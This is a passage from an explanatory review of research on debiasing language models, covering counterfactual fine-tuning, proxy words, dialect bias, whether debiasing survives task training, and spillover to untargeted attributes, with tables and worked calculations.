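| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.176 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 0.181 | 0.343 | 0.096 |
| Questions (QNLI) | 0.365 | 0.178 | 0.091 |

On the first two tasks, hiding random words increased bias, so the choice of gender words mattered. On the third, hiding random words produced about two thirds of the improvement. With RoBERTa, hiding random words reduced bias slightly on all three tasks, and hiding gender words reduced it more. The comparison with random words supports targeting sensitive tokens more strongly than a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning alone would have.

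However, the drop in BERT's average for film reviews depends on one of the six SEAT tests, which measures whether names are associated with mathematics or art. The score on that test fell from 1.15 to 0.31. Without it, the average would have risen from about 0.11 to 0.15. SEAT also measures only internal representations, and the study didn't check whether the classifiers treated men and women more equally.

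The order of the two steps also mattered. When Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues trained BERT to fill in gender words before fine-tuning it for the task, the average effect size was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on all three tasks, reaching 0.551 on the grammar task.

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of swapping is to repeat part of a model's training with only the swaps added. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a saved intermediate version of a model and train it again on the text that originally came next, but swap the gender of pronouns in documents that mention the occupations they want to test. They then compare the result with the version that learned from the original text. Since everything else is the same, any systematic difference comes from the swaps.

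Nadkarni and colleagues found that the pronouns in those documents were not the only cause of the gender bias they measured in coreference resolution. Their method requires the original training data in order and the model's saved intermediate versions, and most developers who adapt a public model have neither. These developers can still fine-tune a second copy on the unswapped sentences, which takes about as much compute as the debiasing run.

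## What the selected examples do not reach

Fine-tuning on sentences with sensitive tokens most directly affects what a model predicts around those tokens. But text can indicate gender or race without them. For example, a biography that never says "she" can still mention a husband, and a comment's grammar alone can reveal its writer's race. Even where the training works, later adapting the model to a task may undo it.

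### Words that stand in for a group

A proxy can carry an association when the group word is absent. One way to find proxies is to look for words that occur with a group word more often than chance would predict. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this:

PMI(x, y) = ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of texts that contain each word, and p(x, y) is the share that contains both. If the words occur independently, p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y) and the PMI is 0. Dividing the PMI by −ln p(x, y) gives a normalised score from −1 (never together) to 1 (always together).

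Suppose a corpus has 1,000 comments, and 20 of them contain "gay".

| Other word | Comments with it | Comments with both | Actual / expected | PMI | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "page" | 400 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "sucks" | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| a misspelled word | 1 | 1 | 50 | 3.91 | 0.57 |

For "sucks", p(x, y) is 0.01 and p(x) · p(y) is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the two words occur together ten times as often as expected. The misspelled word scores even higher, although it occurs only once, possibly by accident.

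Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) used this score to build a debiasing method called D-Bias, described in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*. They applied it while fine-tuning BERT as a classifier, rather than before fine-tuning. D-Bias scores every word in the task's training data against each group word. It then blanks out the group words and every word whose highest score reaches a threshold, and the classifier trains on the remaining text. They chose the threshold for accuracy rather than fairness.

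The proxy words for "gay" included "homophobia", "sexuality", "sucks" and several obscenities. Those for "Muslim" included "islam", but also "tolerent" and "divorce-divorce-divorce", which look like chance co-occurrences that PMI scores too highly. Panda and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also point out that some proxies replace a group word instead of appearing beside it, and co-occurrence counts would miss these.

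One of the two tests of D-Bias used a classifier that labels Wikipedia discussion comments as toxic or harmless. In this dataset, "gay" appears in 0.5% of all comments but 3% of toxic ones. The table shows how often the classifier wrongly labelled harmless comments as toxic, averaged over up to 50 group words. The spread is the standard deviation across those words.

| Training text | False positives, templates (%) | Spread, templates | False positives, real comments (%) | Accuracy, real comments (%) |
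|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.3 | 23.9 | 3.6 | 90.7 |
| Group words blanked out | 7.7 | 24.2 | 3.4 | 90.7 |
| Random 30% of words blanked out | 7.7 | 23.8 | 4.9 | 90.8 |
| D-Bias | 1.8 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 89.8 |

Blanking out only the group words achieved almost nothing. The original classifier labelled nearly every harmless template sentence with "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic. D-Bias greatly reduced this error, but the classifier still mislabelled about 30% of the sentences with "homosexual" and either 18% or 38% of those with "gay" (the paper gives both figures).

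Removing "gay" from the task data fails because the model already has a representation of the word from pretraining. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), a RoBERTa classifier labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. If the web text used in pretraining often contains "gay" as an insult, the model probably represents it as similar to other insults. A classifier that learns from the task data that insults are toxic will then extend this to "gay", even if the word never appears in that data. D-Bias also hides many of the insults that occur with "gay", which weakens the link between the word and toxicity. This may also explain the small drop in accuracy on real comments, since some of those insults are good evidence of toxicity.

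In the other test, classifying biographies by occupation, proxies made less difference. Panda and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised each occupation, and combined the gaps as a root mean square. D-Bias reduced this from 0.145 to 0.088, but blanking out pronouns alone reduced it to 0.103, and blanking out random words reduced it to 0.110. Random blanking achieved about 60% of the reduction that D-Bias did. D-Bias also lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.4%, while blanking out pronouns left it at 85.9%. The paper describes the biographies as already stripped of names and pronouns, so it is unclear what the pronoun version removed.

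The extra benefit of D-Bias was clearer for some individual occupations. The gap for the occupation "model" fell from about 36 percentage points to 12, and the gap for "pastor" fell from 21 to 9.5. Both tasks involve classification, where a few remaining words may be enough to identify the correct label. A language model that has to write fluent text would probably lose more performance from training on sentences with so many words missing.

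### Stereotyped words that stay together

Proxies are also associated with one another. Even if training makes "he" and "she" equally likely near "nurse", "nurse" may still be close to "receptionist" in the model's representations, and both may be far from "engineer".

As a simplified example, suppose a model represents "nurse" as (0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" as (0.4, 0.7) and "engineer" as (−0.5, 0.1), where the first number measures how much closer the word is to "she" than to "he". Setting the first number to zero removes the direct gender association from all three words, but the second numbers (0.8, 0.7 and 0.1) still separate the two jobs stereotyped as female from the one stereotyped as male.

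Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this pattern in word embeddings debiased by two methods. The first method removed the gender direction from finished embeddings. The second trained new embeddings that kept most gender information in a single coordinate, which users could then drop. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most biased towards each gender before debiasing and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original gender bias for 92.5% of the words with the first method and 85.6% with the second, compared with 99.9% and 100% before debiasing.

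They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. It was 88.9% accurate on embeddings debiased with the first method and 96.5% accurate on those debiased with the second. A system that screens job applications could use the same information, for example by learning to prefer one set of stereotyped words over the other.

Some of this clustering reflects topic rather than prejudice. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm could separate many of them without relying on a stereotype. The results for occupations are stronger evidence of prejudice. Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-biased words among each occupation's nearest neighbours and compared this count with the occupation's original bias. The correlation fell only from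 0.747 to 0.606 with the first method and from 0.820 to 0.792 with the second.

These were static embeddings, and neither method continued training a pretrained language model. Training on counterfactual pairs can change all of a model's weights, so it might also loosen the clusters. But comparing "he" with "she" does not directly train the model to change the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist", so a developer would have to measure that similarity separately.

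### Group words missing from the list

Even when a word list matches its own words correctly, it can omit others that name a group. One can easily test whether debiasing extends to omitted words by leaving some out on purpose. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) did this with toxic-comment classifiers in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They randomly assigned 35 identity words to training and held out 12 others, then measured how much the predicted probability of toxicity changed when one identity word replaced another.

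They compared three methods. The first replaced every listed word with the same placeholder, and the second added swapped copies to the training data, as in CDA. The third added a fairness penalty:

penalty = λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the classifier's raw score, x is a comment and x′ is the same comment with the identity words swapped. If x scores 1.5 and x′ scores 0.5, a λ of 5 adds 5 to the loss. The table gives the average change in predicted probability for harmless comments, where 0 is ideal.

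| Method | Listed words | Held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The strongest penalty removed almost 99% of the gap for listed words but only 16% for held-out words. A developer who tested only the listed words would have concluded that the penalty had removed nearly all of the bias.

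The classifier's word embeddings suggest why so little of the effect carried over to unlisted words. With the strongest penalty, the average cosine similarity between listed words rose from 0.25 to 0.87. The penalty made these words nearly interchangeable to the classifier, which has little effect on how it handles words that never appeared in a pair.

Replacing listed words with a placeholder can widen a gap in predicted toxicity. "Some people are Muslim" originally scored 0.46, while the same sentence with the held-out word "Christian" scored 0.04. With the placeholder, the scores rose to 0.61 and 0.16, so the difference grew from 0.42 to 0.45. The strongest penalty gave both sentences a score of 0.14, which was much better than its average result for held-out words.

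Garg and colleagues used small convolutional networks, not pretrained language models. A pretrained model already represents related words similarly, so debiasing might spread further from listed words to unlisted ones. A related check of the model-editing method BiasEdit replaces test words with synonyms.

### Dialect

A text can indicate a group without containing any word that would belong on a list of sensitive terms. The evidence for this, and for the implicit associations discussed below, comes from Hofmann and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues. They studied general-purpose models, some with alignment training (such as training on human preferences) and some without, but did not test fine-tuning on sentences that contain sensitive terms. Their results are relevant here because alignment training also seems to work best where a group is named.

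In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared how language models judge speakers of African American English and standard American English. Their data included 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers inserted each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

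When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It associated speakers of African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Tests with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with text containing errors suggested that a general bias against non-standard language could not explain the difference.

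Dialect also affected decisions in artificial trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

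Hofmann and colleagues tested whether human feedback reduces dialect bias by comparing GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with such feedback. On their measure of stereotype strength, overt bias, which appears in response to direct questions, fell from 0.135 to −0.119. Bias in response to dialect went from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison rests on nine prompts and one pair of models, which may also differ in other ways. It gives good reason to doubt that feedback on overt bias fixes dialect bias, but it does not show that feedback makes dialect bias worse.

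A word list would not help much with dialect. It could include "finna", which marks the near future, but many features of African American English are grammatical, such as leaving out "is" or using "be" for habitual actions. A developer would need a dialect classifier to select sentences and a translation of each whole sentence to form a pair. The translated tweets could provide a small set of such pairs, though Hofmann and colleagues used them only for measurement.

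### Bias that direct questions miss

Implicit associations can survive even when a text contains the relevant group word. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adapts word-association prompts from Bai and colleagues (2025), and both papers report implicit bias in models that seem unbiased when asked directly. An explicit prompt asks how strongly the model agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". An implicit prompt gives the model the same words and asks it to pair them.

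Sun and colleagues ran 9,232 such prompts on the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining. The prompts covered weapons, guilt and negative traits. The table shows how often each model endorsed or produced the pairing unfavourable to "black".

| Prompt | Ideal | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

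Alignment therefore nearly eliminated the bias on one test while greatly increasing it on the other. Sun and colleagues suspect that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours in the implicit prompts, so the words don't trigger its learned caution about race. When they added a hint that the words were colours, the share of unfavourable pairings barely changed, at 93.6%. When they replaced the words with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the share for Black names dropped to 38.5%, which reversed the direction of the bias.

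In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they then copied the internal activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour. In the aligned model, this raised the probability of "color" by 0.188 more than that of "race". In the base model, the difference was only −0.022, so neither meaning dominated. In the reverse intervention, replacing the aligned model's activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the share of unfavourable pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, and changes to early layers worked best.

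These experiments support the explanation but also raise a doubt about the main result. If the model takes "black" to mean a colour, its pairing of the word with guilt or negativity may partly reflect expressions such as "black mark" rather than bias against Black people. The results with names, where the racial meaning is much clearer, show no bias against Black people. The implicit score could still predict harm in texts where "black" is ambiguous, but Sun and colleagues did not test decisions about people in these experiments.

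If their explanation is right and a model needs to recognise race to avoid a racial stereotype, some fairness penalties could reduce explicit bias but increase implicit bias. At high weights, Huang and colleagues' embedding penalty made the model largely ignore the sensitive word, and a similar penalty on "black" and "white" could have this effect. The experiments described here don't show this for subset fine-tuning, but a developer could check for it by running both kinds of prompt before and after debiasing.

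### Does debiasing survive training for a task?

People who download a debiased model often train it further on data the original developer never saw. The evidence on whether debiasing still helps after that training appears contradictory. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that debiasing can carry over to later tasks, while Steed and colleagues found that it made almost no difference.

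Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with debiasing. They kept the main network, discarded the final classification layer, and fine-tuned the model on a second task without any debiasing. For hate speech, the debiasing loss was

L = L_task + α · Σ φ(w, x)²

where φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction when a listed group word w is removed from text x, and α is a weight. If removing "Muslim" changes the prediction by 0.4, the penalty is 0.16α. Unlike the penalties on counterfactual pairs, this one compares a sentence with the same sentence minus the group word.

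The table shows results for two hate-speech datasets, one from the social network Gab and one from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between each group word's false-positive rate in a set of template sentences and the overall rate, so lower is better. Brackets show the variation between runs.

| First task → second task | Second task only | First task without debiasing | First task with debiasing | Debiasing on the second task |
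|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → other half of Gab | 21.5 (2.8) | 17.7 (2.1) | 10.0 (1.1) | 4.8 (1.1) |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 (5.7) | 14.0 (0.8) | 12.2 (3.3) | 4.2 (1.6) |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 (5.1) | 8.3 (2.5) | 6.9 (1.1) | 3.8 (0.4) |

When both tasks used the same dataset, the effect of debiasing clearly carried over to the second task. With two different datasets, however, training on the first task without debiasing produced 70% or more of the improvement, and the part that debiasing added was smaller than the variation between runs. A separate test on harmless sentences from *The New York Times* was more encouraging. After transfer from Gab to Stormfront, the debiased model correctly accepted 81.2% of them, compared with 77.0% for a model trained on the same first task without debiasing. In all three rows, debiasing directly on the second task worked much better than transfer.

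Transfer failed in some cases. When Jin and colleagues moved a debiased model from classifying biographies to coreference resolution, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 without debiasing and 8.0 when they skipped the first task. Debiasing for group words and dialect together was also unstable. In one combination, the score on Gab was 21.3, compared with 12.4 for the same transfer without debiasing.

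Where transfer did work, Jin and colleagues found a possible reason in the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. Debiasing reduced both the influence of group words on predictions and the gradient of that influence, so the second round of training was less likely to restore it. Freezing the debiased network to preserve the effect gave mixed results. It lowered the score from 12.2 to 7.8 for transfer from Stormfront to Gab but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 in the other direction, and the models became worse at detecting hate speech in both cases.

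Steed and colleagues altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it to classify biographies or toxic comments. In one experiment, they estimated the direction of gender bias in its embeddings and subtracted it. This reduced the pretrained model's preference for one pronoun over the other with each occupation, but had little effect on the final classifier. However strongly they applied the method, the classifier still recognised male surgeons at about 1.3 times the rate it recognised female surgeons.

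They concluded that the task data explain most of the bias in the final classifiers. In a regression on the biographies, a 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A reduction in pretrained bias as large as the one they achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. But when they balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed, so the regression does not show that pronoun counts cause the bias. The counts may reflect other differences between men's and women's biographies.

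For the experiments on toxic comments, the table shows how strongly each classifier's pattern of bias across the group words correlates with that of an ordinary pretrained classifier. A correlation of 1 would mean the same pattern.

| Model before task training | Group words kept in task data | Group words removed from task data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (reference) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

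Pretraining and task data can each reproduce much of the bias without the other, so cleaning only the pretrained model or only the task data leaves bias from the other source. The comparison between the pretrained model and the one with random weights is rough, because with the group words kept, the pretrained model was 94.3% accurate and the other only 67.4%. Correlation also measures only whether the pattern of bias stays the same, not whether the bias is equally large.

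The studies by Jin and colleagues and by Steed and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jin and colleagues trained the whole network on a labelled task, often one similar to the later task, and penalised reliance on group words. Steed and colleagues debiased the embeddings without training the model on any such task. Steed and colleagues consider Jin and colleagues' results compatible with their own, since both show that fine-tuning can overwrite some of what a model learned in pretraining.

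Fine-tuning on sentences that contain sensitive terms falls between these designs. It can change the whole network, as Jin and colleagues' method does, but it usually trains the model to predict words rather than task labels. The closest evidence is mixed. Pretraining on swapped sentences helped Webster and colleagues' model on coreference resolution but not on biographies, while Arzaghi and colleagues' unlearning usually made later classifiers fairer. Someone who only prompts a debiased model avoids the problem.

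### When task data can overwrite pretrained bias

Experiments with images suggest that the amount of task data matters. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) deliberately biased a vision model by pretraining it to distinguish men from women. They then fine-tuned it, along with models pretrained to recognise other features such as hats, on 1,024 photographs of faces. After fine-tuning, the biased model was no more biased than the most biased of the others for 7 of 11 attributes. For the remaining four, including earrings and bags under the eyes, some of the pretrained bias carried over.

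More task data reduced this effect. For earrings, the difference between the biased model and the comparison model disappeared at about 512 images. For bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender in the data, the difference disappeared at about 4,096 images.

Changing the balance of the task data also helped. In one experiment, 20% of the images showing bags under the eyes were of women. After fine-tuning, the widely used pretrained model MoCo was good at recognising the attribute, but its false-positive rates for women and men differed by 0.46. Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of women in the training images with this attribute without changing the test set.

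| Share of women | AUC | False-positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

These results required additional images. Giving more weight to existing images of women worked less well but still reduced the difference from 0.45 to 0.17 at 40%, with a slightly lower AUC.

Rebalancing may be less effective for text, since it failed when Steed and colleagues tried it on biographies. They point out that rebalancing changes how often each group appears but not the sentences around the words. Wang and Russakovsky tested only one type of network, and their definition of bias did not cover stereotyped portrayals.

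Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement between the text studies. Steed and colleagues had more than 400,000 biographies and nearly 130,000 comments, whereas Jin and colleagues' Gab dataset has about 27,000 posts. If language models behave like the vision models, debiasing before task training should matter most when the task dataset is small. A direct test would be to fine-tune a debiased model and the original model on increasing amounts of the same task data and record where their bias scores converge.

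## What happens to other groups and attributes

Fine-tuning a model on sentences about gender may also change how it treats race, religion and age, because many of the same weights handle all of them. This can reduce or increase bias on those other attributes. No study seems to have fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way on sentences selected for their gender words and then tested it on a wide range of other attributes. The evidence comes instead from studies of preference training, edits to a model's internals, prompts, generated training examples and classifiers for tabular data.

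### How a training step for one attribute affects another

Suppose L_A is a loss that measures gender bias and L_B is one that measures religious bias, for instance a fairness penalty on sentences about Christians and Muslims. The gradient ∇L_A contains one number for each weight in the model, the rate at which L_A rises as that weight increases. To reduce L_A, a training step changes the weights by −η∇L_A, where η is the step size. If the step is small, its effect on the other loss is roughly

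change in L_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this dot product to estimate how training on one example changes the loss on another. A step lowers the other loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if negative, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

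Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient of its gender-bias loss L_A is (2, 1), and the learning rate η is 0.01. One gradient descent step on L_A lowers gender bias by about 0.01 × (2² + 1²) = 0.05. The step's effect on religious bias depends on the gradient of L_B, the religious-bias loss.

| Gradient of religious bias | Dot product with (2, 1) | Change in religious bias |
|---|---|---|
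| (1, 3) | 2 + 3 = 5 | −0.05 |
| (−3, 1) | −6 + 1 = −5 | +0.05 |
| (−1, 2) | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 |

The step lowers both weights, which reduces both kinds of bias in the first row. In the second row, lowering the first weight increases religious bias and lowering the second reduces it only slightly, so religious bias rises overall.

The approximation holds only for one small step, because the gradients change as training continues. Suppose a model has a single weight w, gender bias is (w − 4)²/2, religious bias is (w − 1)²/2, and training to reduce gender bias starts at w = 0. Both biases fall until w reaches 1, after which religious bias rises. When gender bias reaches zero at w = 4, religious bias is 4.5, nine times its starting value of 0.5. Debiasing for one attribute could therefore reduce bias on another at first but increase it if training continues.

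In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated gradients would be almost at right angles, so a noticeable spillover suggests that both losses depend on some of the same features. The shared features could be social, since a sentence about a hijab involves both gender and religion. They could also be the format of a test or the model's general tendency to commit to an answer. None of the debiasing studies below measured these gradients, so the formula explains how spillover can happen but not what caused it in a given experiment.

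### Preference training on gender questions

In the closest direct test, Paraschou and colleagues trained three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on 3,847 gender questions from the BBQ benchmark. They then tested the models on 961 other gender questions and on nine untargeted attributes, counting BBQ's 864 questions about transgender people as a separate attribute.

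Their training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. If training raises the chosen answer from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the rejected one from 0.4 to 0.2, the bracket becomes log 1.5 − log 0.5 ≈ 1.10, and the loss falls to 0.640.

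Each BBQ question has three options, so it produced two training pairs, one for each wrong answer. For an ambiguous question, the chosen answer was "unknown" or an equivalent, and the rejected answers were the two people. For a disambiguated question, the chosen answer was the person who fit the facts given, and the rejected answers were the other person and "unknown". Half of the pairs therefore rewarded "unknown", and a quarter penalised it.

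When Paraschou and colleagues combined both kinds of question, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. The average gain was 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. These averages include the gender questions, including those used for training. Without the gender questions, the average gains are 13.0, 5.9 and 3.6 points.

Each cell in the table gives two changes in percentage points, the first for ambiguous questions and the second for disambiguated ones.

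| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (held-out questions) | +10.8 / +29.6 | +19.8 / +10.6 | +0.6 / +8.1 |
| Transgender identity | +4.4 / +23.4 | +3.9 / +19.0 | +0.7 / +3.2 |
| Age | +1.9 / +23.6 | +6.4 / +9.7 | +8.4 / +3.3 |
| Disability | +2.2 / +26.7 | −4.0 / +9.1 | +4.2 / +4.9 |
| Nationality | +4.2 / +20.0 | +3.3 / +4.4 | +3.1 / +2.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 / +25.1 | −14.3 / +20.3 | −2.4 / +8.8 |
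| Race and ethnicity | +6.6 / +25.5 | +11.6 / +3.5 | +1.5 / +1.3 |
| Religion | +0.9 / +23.5 | +2.4 / +17.2 | +2.8 / +7.3 |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 / +26.4 | −0.8 / +8.2 | +1.2 / +6.6 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 / +33.2 | −5.6 / +12.6 | −0.2 / +7.4 |

(For Qwen, the published ambiguous baselines for transgender identity and sexual orientation don't fit the paper's other figures. The table uses the baselines that those figures imply.)

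Fine-tuning improved all 27 scores for untargeted attributes on disambiguated questions and 19 of the 27 on ambiguous ones. But the gains on ambiguous questions were small outside gender. Llama's published average gain of 3.7 points on these questions comes almost entirely from gender, and the nine untargeted attributes gained only 0.3 points on average.

All three models got worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance (p < 0.001 for each). Llama also got worse on sexual orientation (p = 0.003) and disability (p = 0.011). With 27 comparisons, a strict correction for multiple testing would require p below about 0.002, and only the physical appearance results meet that standard. Even those p-values are probably too small, because the test treats questions as independent and BBQ generates many near-copies from each template. Still, the same attribute is unlikely to have worsened by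 chance in three models from different companies.

The average rose, hiding the declines, because half of the questions improved by more than the other half got worse. Paraschou and colleagues compare the hidden declines to Simpson's paradox, but this explanation is simpler than that paradox, in which a trend reverses when one splits the data.

### Did bias on physical appearance increase?

Accuracy fell because the models named a person more often when they should have answered "unknown". Mistral did this on 11.2% of ambiguous questions about appearance before fine-tuning and 22.3% afterwards. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the named person fit the stereotype, so the drop doesn't show that the models became more prejudiced.

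BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions, (1 − accuracy) × s, would help settle this, but Paraschou and colleagues report only accuracy. The term s reflects how consistently the people a model names match the stereotype. If Mistral's s was 0.5 both before and after fine-tuning, its bias score doubled from 0.056 to 0.111. If s fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the score dropped to 0.045, even though the model made twice as many errors.

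One possible explanation is that training made the models more likely to name someone. Physical appearance had the lowest accuracy on disambiguated questions in all three models before training, so it had the most room for such a shift. After training, accuracy on those questions rose by 8.8 to 25.1 points, while accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell. But this can't fully explain the pattern, because Mistral's accuracy on disambiguated questions about sexual orientation started almost as low and rose even more, yet its accuracy on the ambiguous ones hardly changed.

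The shared format makes the improvements on other groups and attributes hard to interpret too. Every training and test item came from BBQ and had the same structure, with a short context, a question and an "unknown" option. A model could learn from the gender questions to answer "unknown" unless the context gives a reason not to, and this rule would help on religion or age questions without changing any association with those groups. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate what the models learned about content from what they learned about format. A control model trained on BBQ-style questions about an unrelated topic, such as two brands of washing machine, would help separate the two.

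Mistral's scores are also harder to compare because, before training, it often failed to answer with a single letter as instructed, and the accuracy figures cover only valid answers. Its valid answers to age questions rose from 3,295 to 3,643 out of 3,680, so the scores before and after training cover somewhat different questions. This doesn't explain the drop on physical appearance, where Mistral's correct answers fell from 672 to 612 even though its valid answers rose from 757 to 787. Llama and Qwen gave almost no invalid answers at any point.

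The experiment shows that a developer can't assume gender training doesn't affect other attributes, even when the overall score improves. It is weaker evidence about training on selected sentences, where the model learns to predict words and no answer is right or wrong.

### 160 interventions on ten models

Chand and colleagues tested for spillover across a wider range of models and methods, applying four debiasing methods to ten models and targeting gender, race, religion and profession in turn. They used StereoSet to score each of the 160 combinations on all four attributes. The targeted attribute's ICAT score, which combines stereotyping with language modelling, improved significantly in 20.6% of cases. Scores for untargeted attributes got significantly worse in 31.5% of 480 evaluations.

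One of the four methods adds an instruction to the prompt, such as a request to treat all genders equally. Another, BiasEdit, uses small auxiliary networks to edit the model's weights. The other two remove a "bias direction" from the model's hidden states as it runs, without changing the weights. One does this at a single layer and the other at the last five. None of the four is ordinary fine-tuning on sentences with sensitive tokens.

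To find that direction, Chand and colleagues compared the hidden states for phrases such as "He is" and "She is". They then subtracted the part of each hidden state h that lies along the direction v:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Removing the gender component from a word's hidden state can strengthen or weaken its racial association, depending on the word. For example, suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and the race direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the two overlap. A word with the hidden state (0.8, −0.6) has no racial association, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Removing the gender component leaves (0, −0.6), which has a racial association of −0.48. For a word at (0.6, 0.8), removing it reduces the racial association from 1 to 0.64.

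The 31.5% is too high to be due to chance. If the methods had had no effect, the usual significance test would have flagged a deterioration in about 2.5% of evaluations. But ICAT also falls when language modelling gets worse. On average, language modelling got worse in seven of the ten models, and it generally declined more in smaller models.

The average changes also look more like general damage than like bias moving from one attribute to another. Targeting race lowered the ICAT score for profession by 3.20 points, and targeting profession itself lowered it by 3.16. If debiasing had only moved bias between attributes, the targeted attribute's score should have improved.

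It is also unclear how well the methods worked on their targets. The share of runs that lowered the targeted stereotype score ranged from 35% for the single-layer method to 72.5% for BiasEdit, and was about 49% across all four methods, close to what random changes would produce. Because the methods often failed on their targets, their side effects are weak evidence about the side effects of a method that works.

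Among untargeted attributes, religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, followed by gender. Chand and colleagues suggest that models' representations of religion overlap heavily with those of other attributes, because much of the text they learn from discusses religion together with ethnicity, gender roles and jobs. But they point out that religion and gender have the fewest test items, with 78 and 242 respectively, compared with 827 for profession and 976 for race.

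The small number of religion items could account for much of the pattern. At a stereotype score of 50, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 78), or about 5.7 points, for the 78 religion items and 1.6 points for race. Comparing the same items before and after an intervention removes some of this uncertainty, but the religion score is still noisier than the race score. If an intervention flipped the model's preference on a random eighth of the items, with flips in either direction equally likely, the religion score would typically move by about 4 points and the race score by about 1, so religion would look more vulnerable even though the intervention disturbed both equally.

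### When untargeted attributes improve

Spillover can also look strongly positive. Lan and colleagues debiased five small models for gender and race only, by training them to make the same predictions for different demographic terms. They then scored the models on all nine categories of CrowS-Pairs. The table gives the scores before and after debiasing for the three English models, where 50 is ideal.

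| Category | BERT | ALBERT | TinyBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (targeted) | 58.0 → 50.0 | 57.3 → 54.3 | 50.8 → 48.1 |
| Race (targeted) | 58.1 → 47.5 | 51.4 → 53.5 | 68.2 → 45.7 |
| Socioeconomic status | 59.9 → 54.1 | 60.5 → 63.4 | 68.0 → 41.3 |
| Nationality | 62.9 → 64.2 | 51.6 → 47.2 | 54.7 → 46.5 |
| Religion | 71.4 → 43.8 | 59.1 → 50.5 | 31.4 → 33.3 |
| Age | 55.2 → 63.2 | 66.5 → 55.2 | 58.6 → 46.0 |
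| Sexual orientation | 67.9 → 45.2 | 75.0 → 71.4 | 47.6 → 65.5 |
| Physical appearance | 63.5 → 58.7 | 46.0 → 58.7 | 47.6 → 49.2 |
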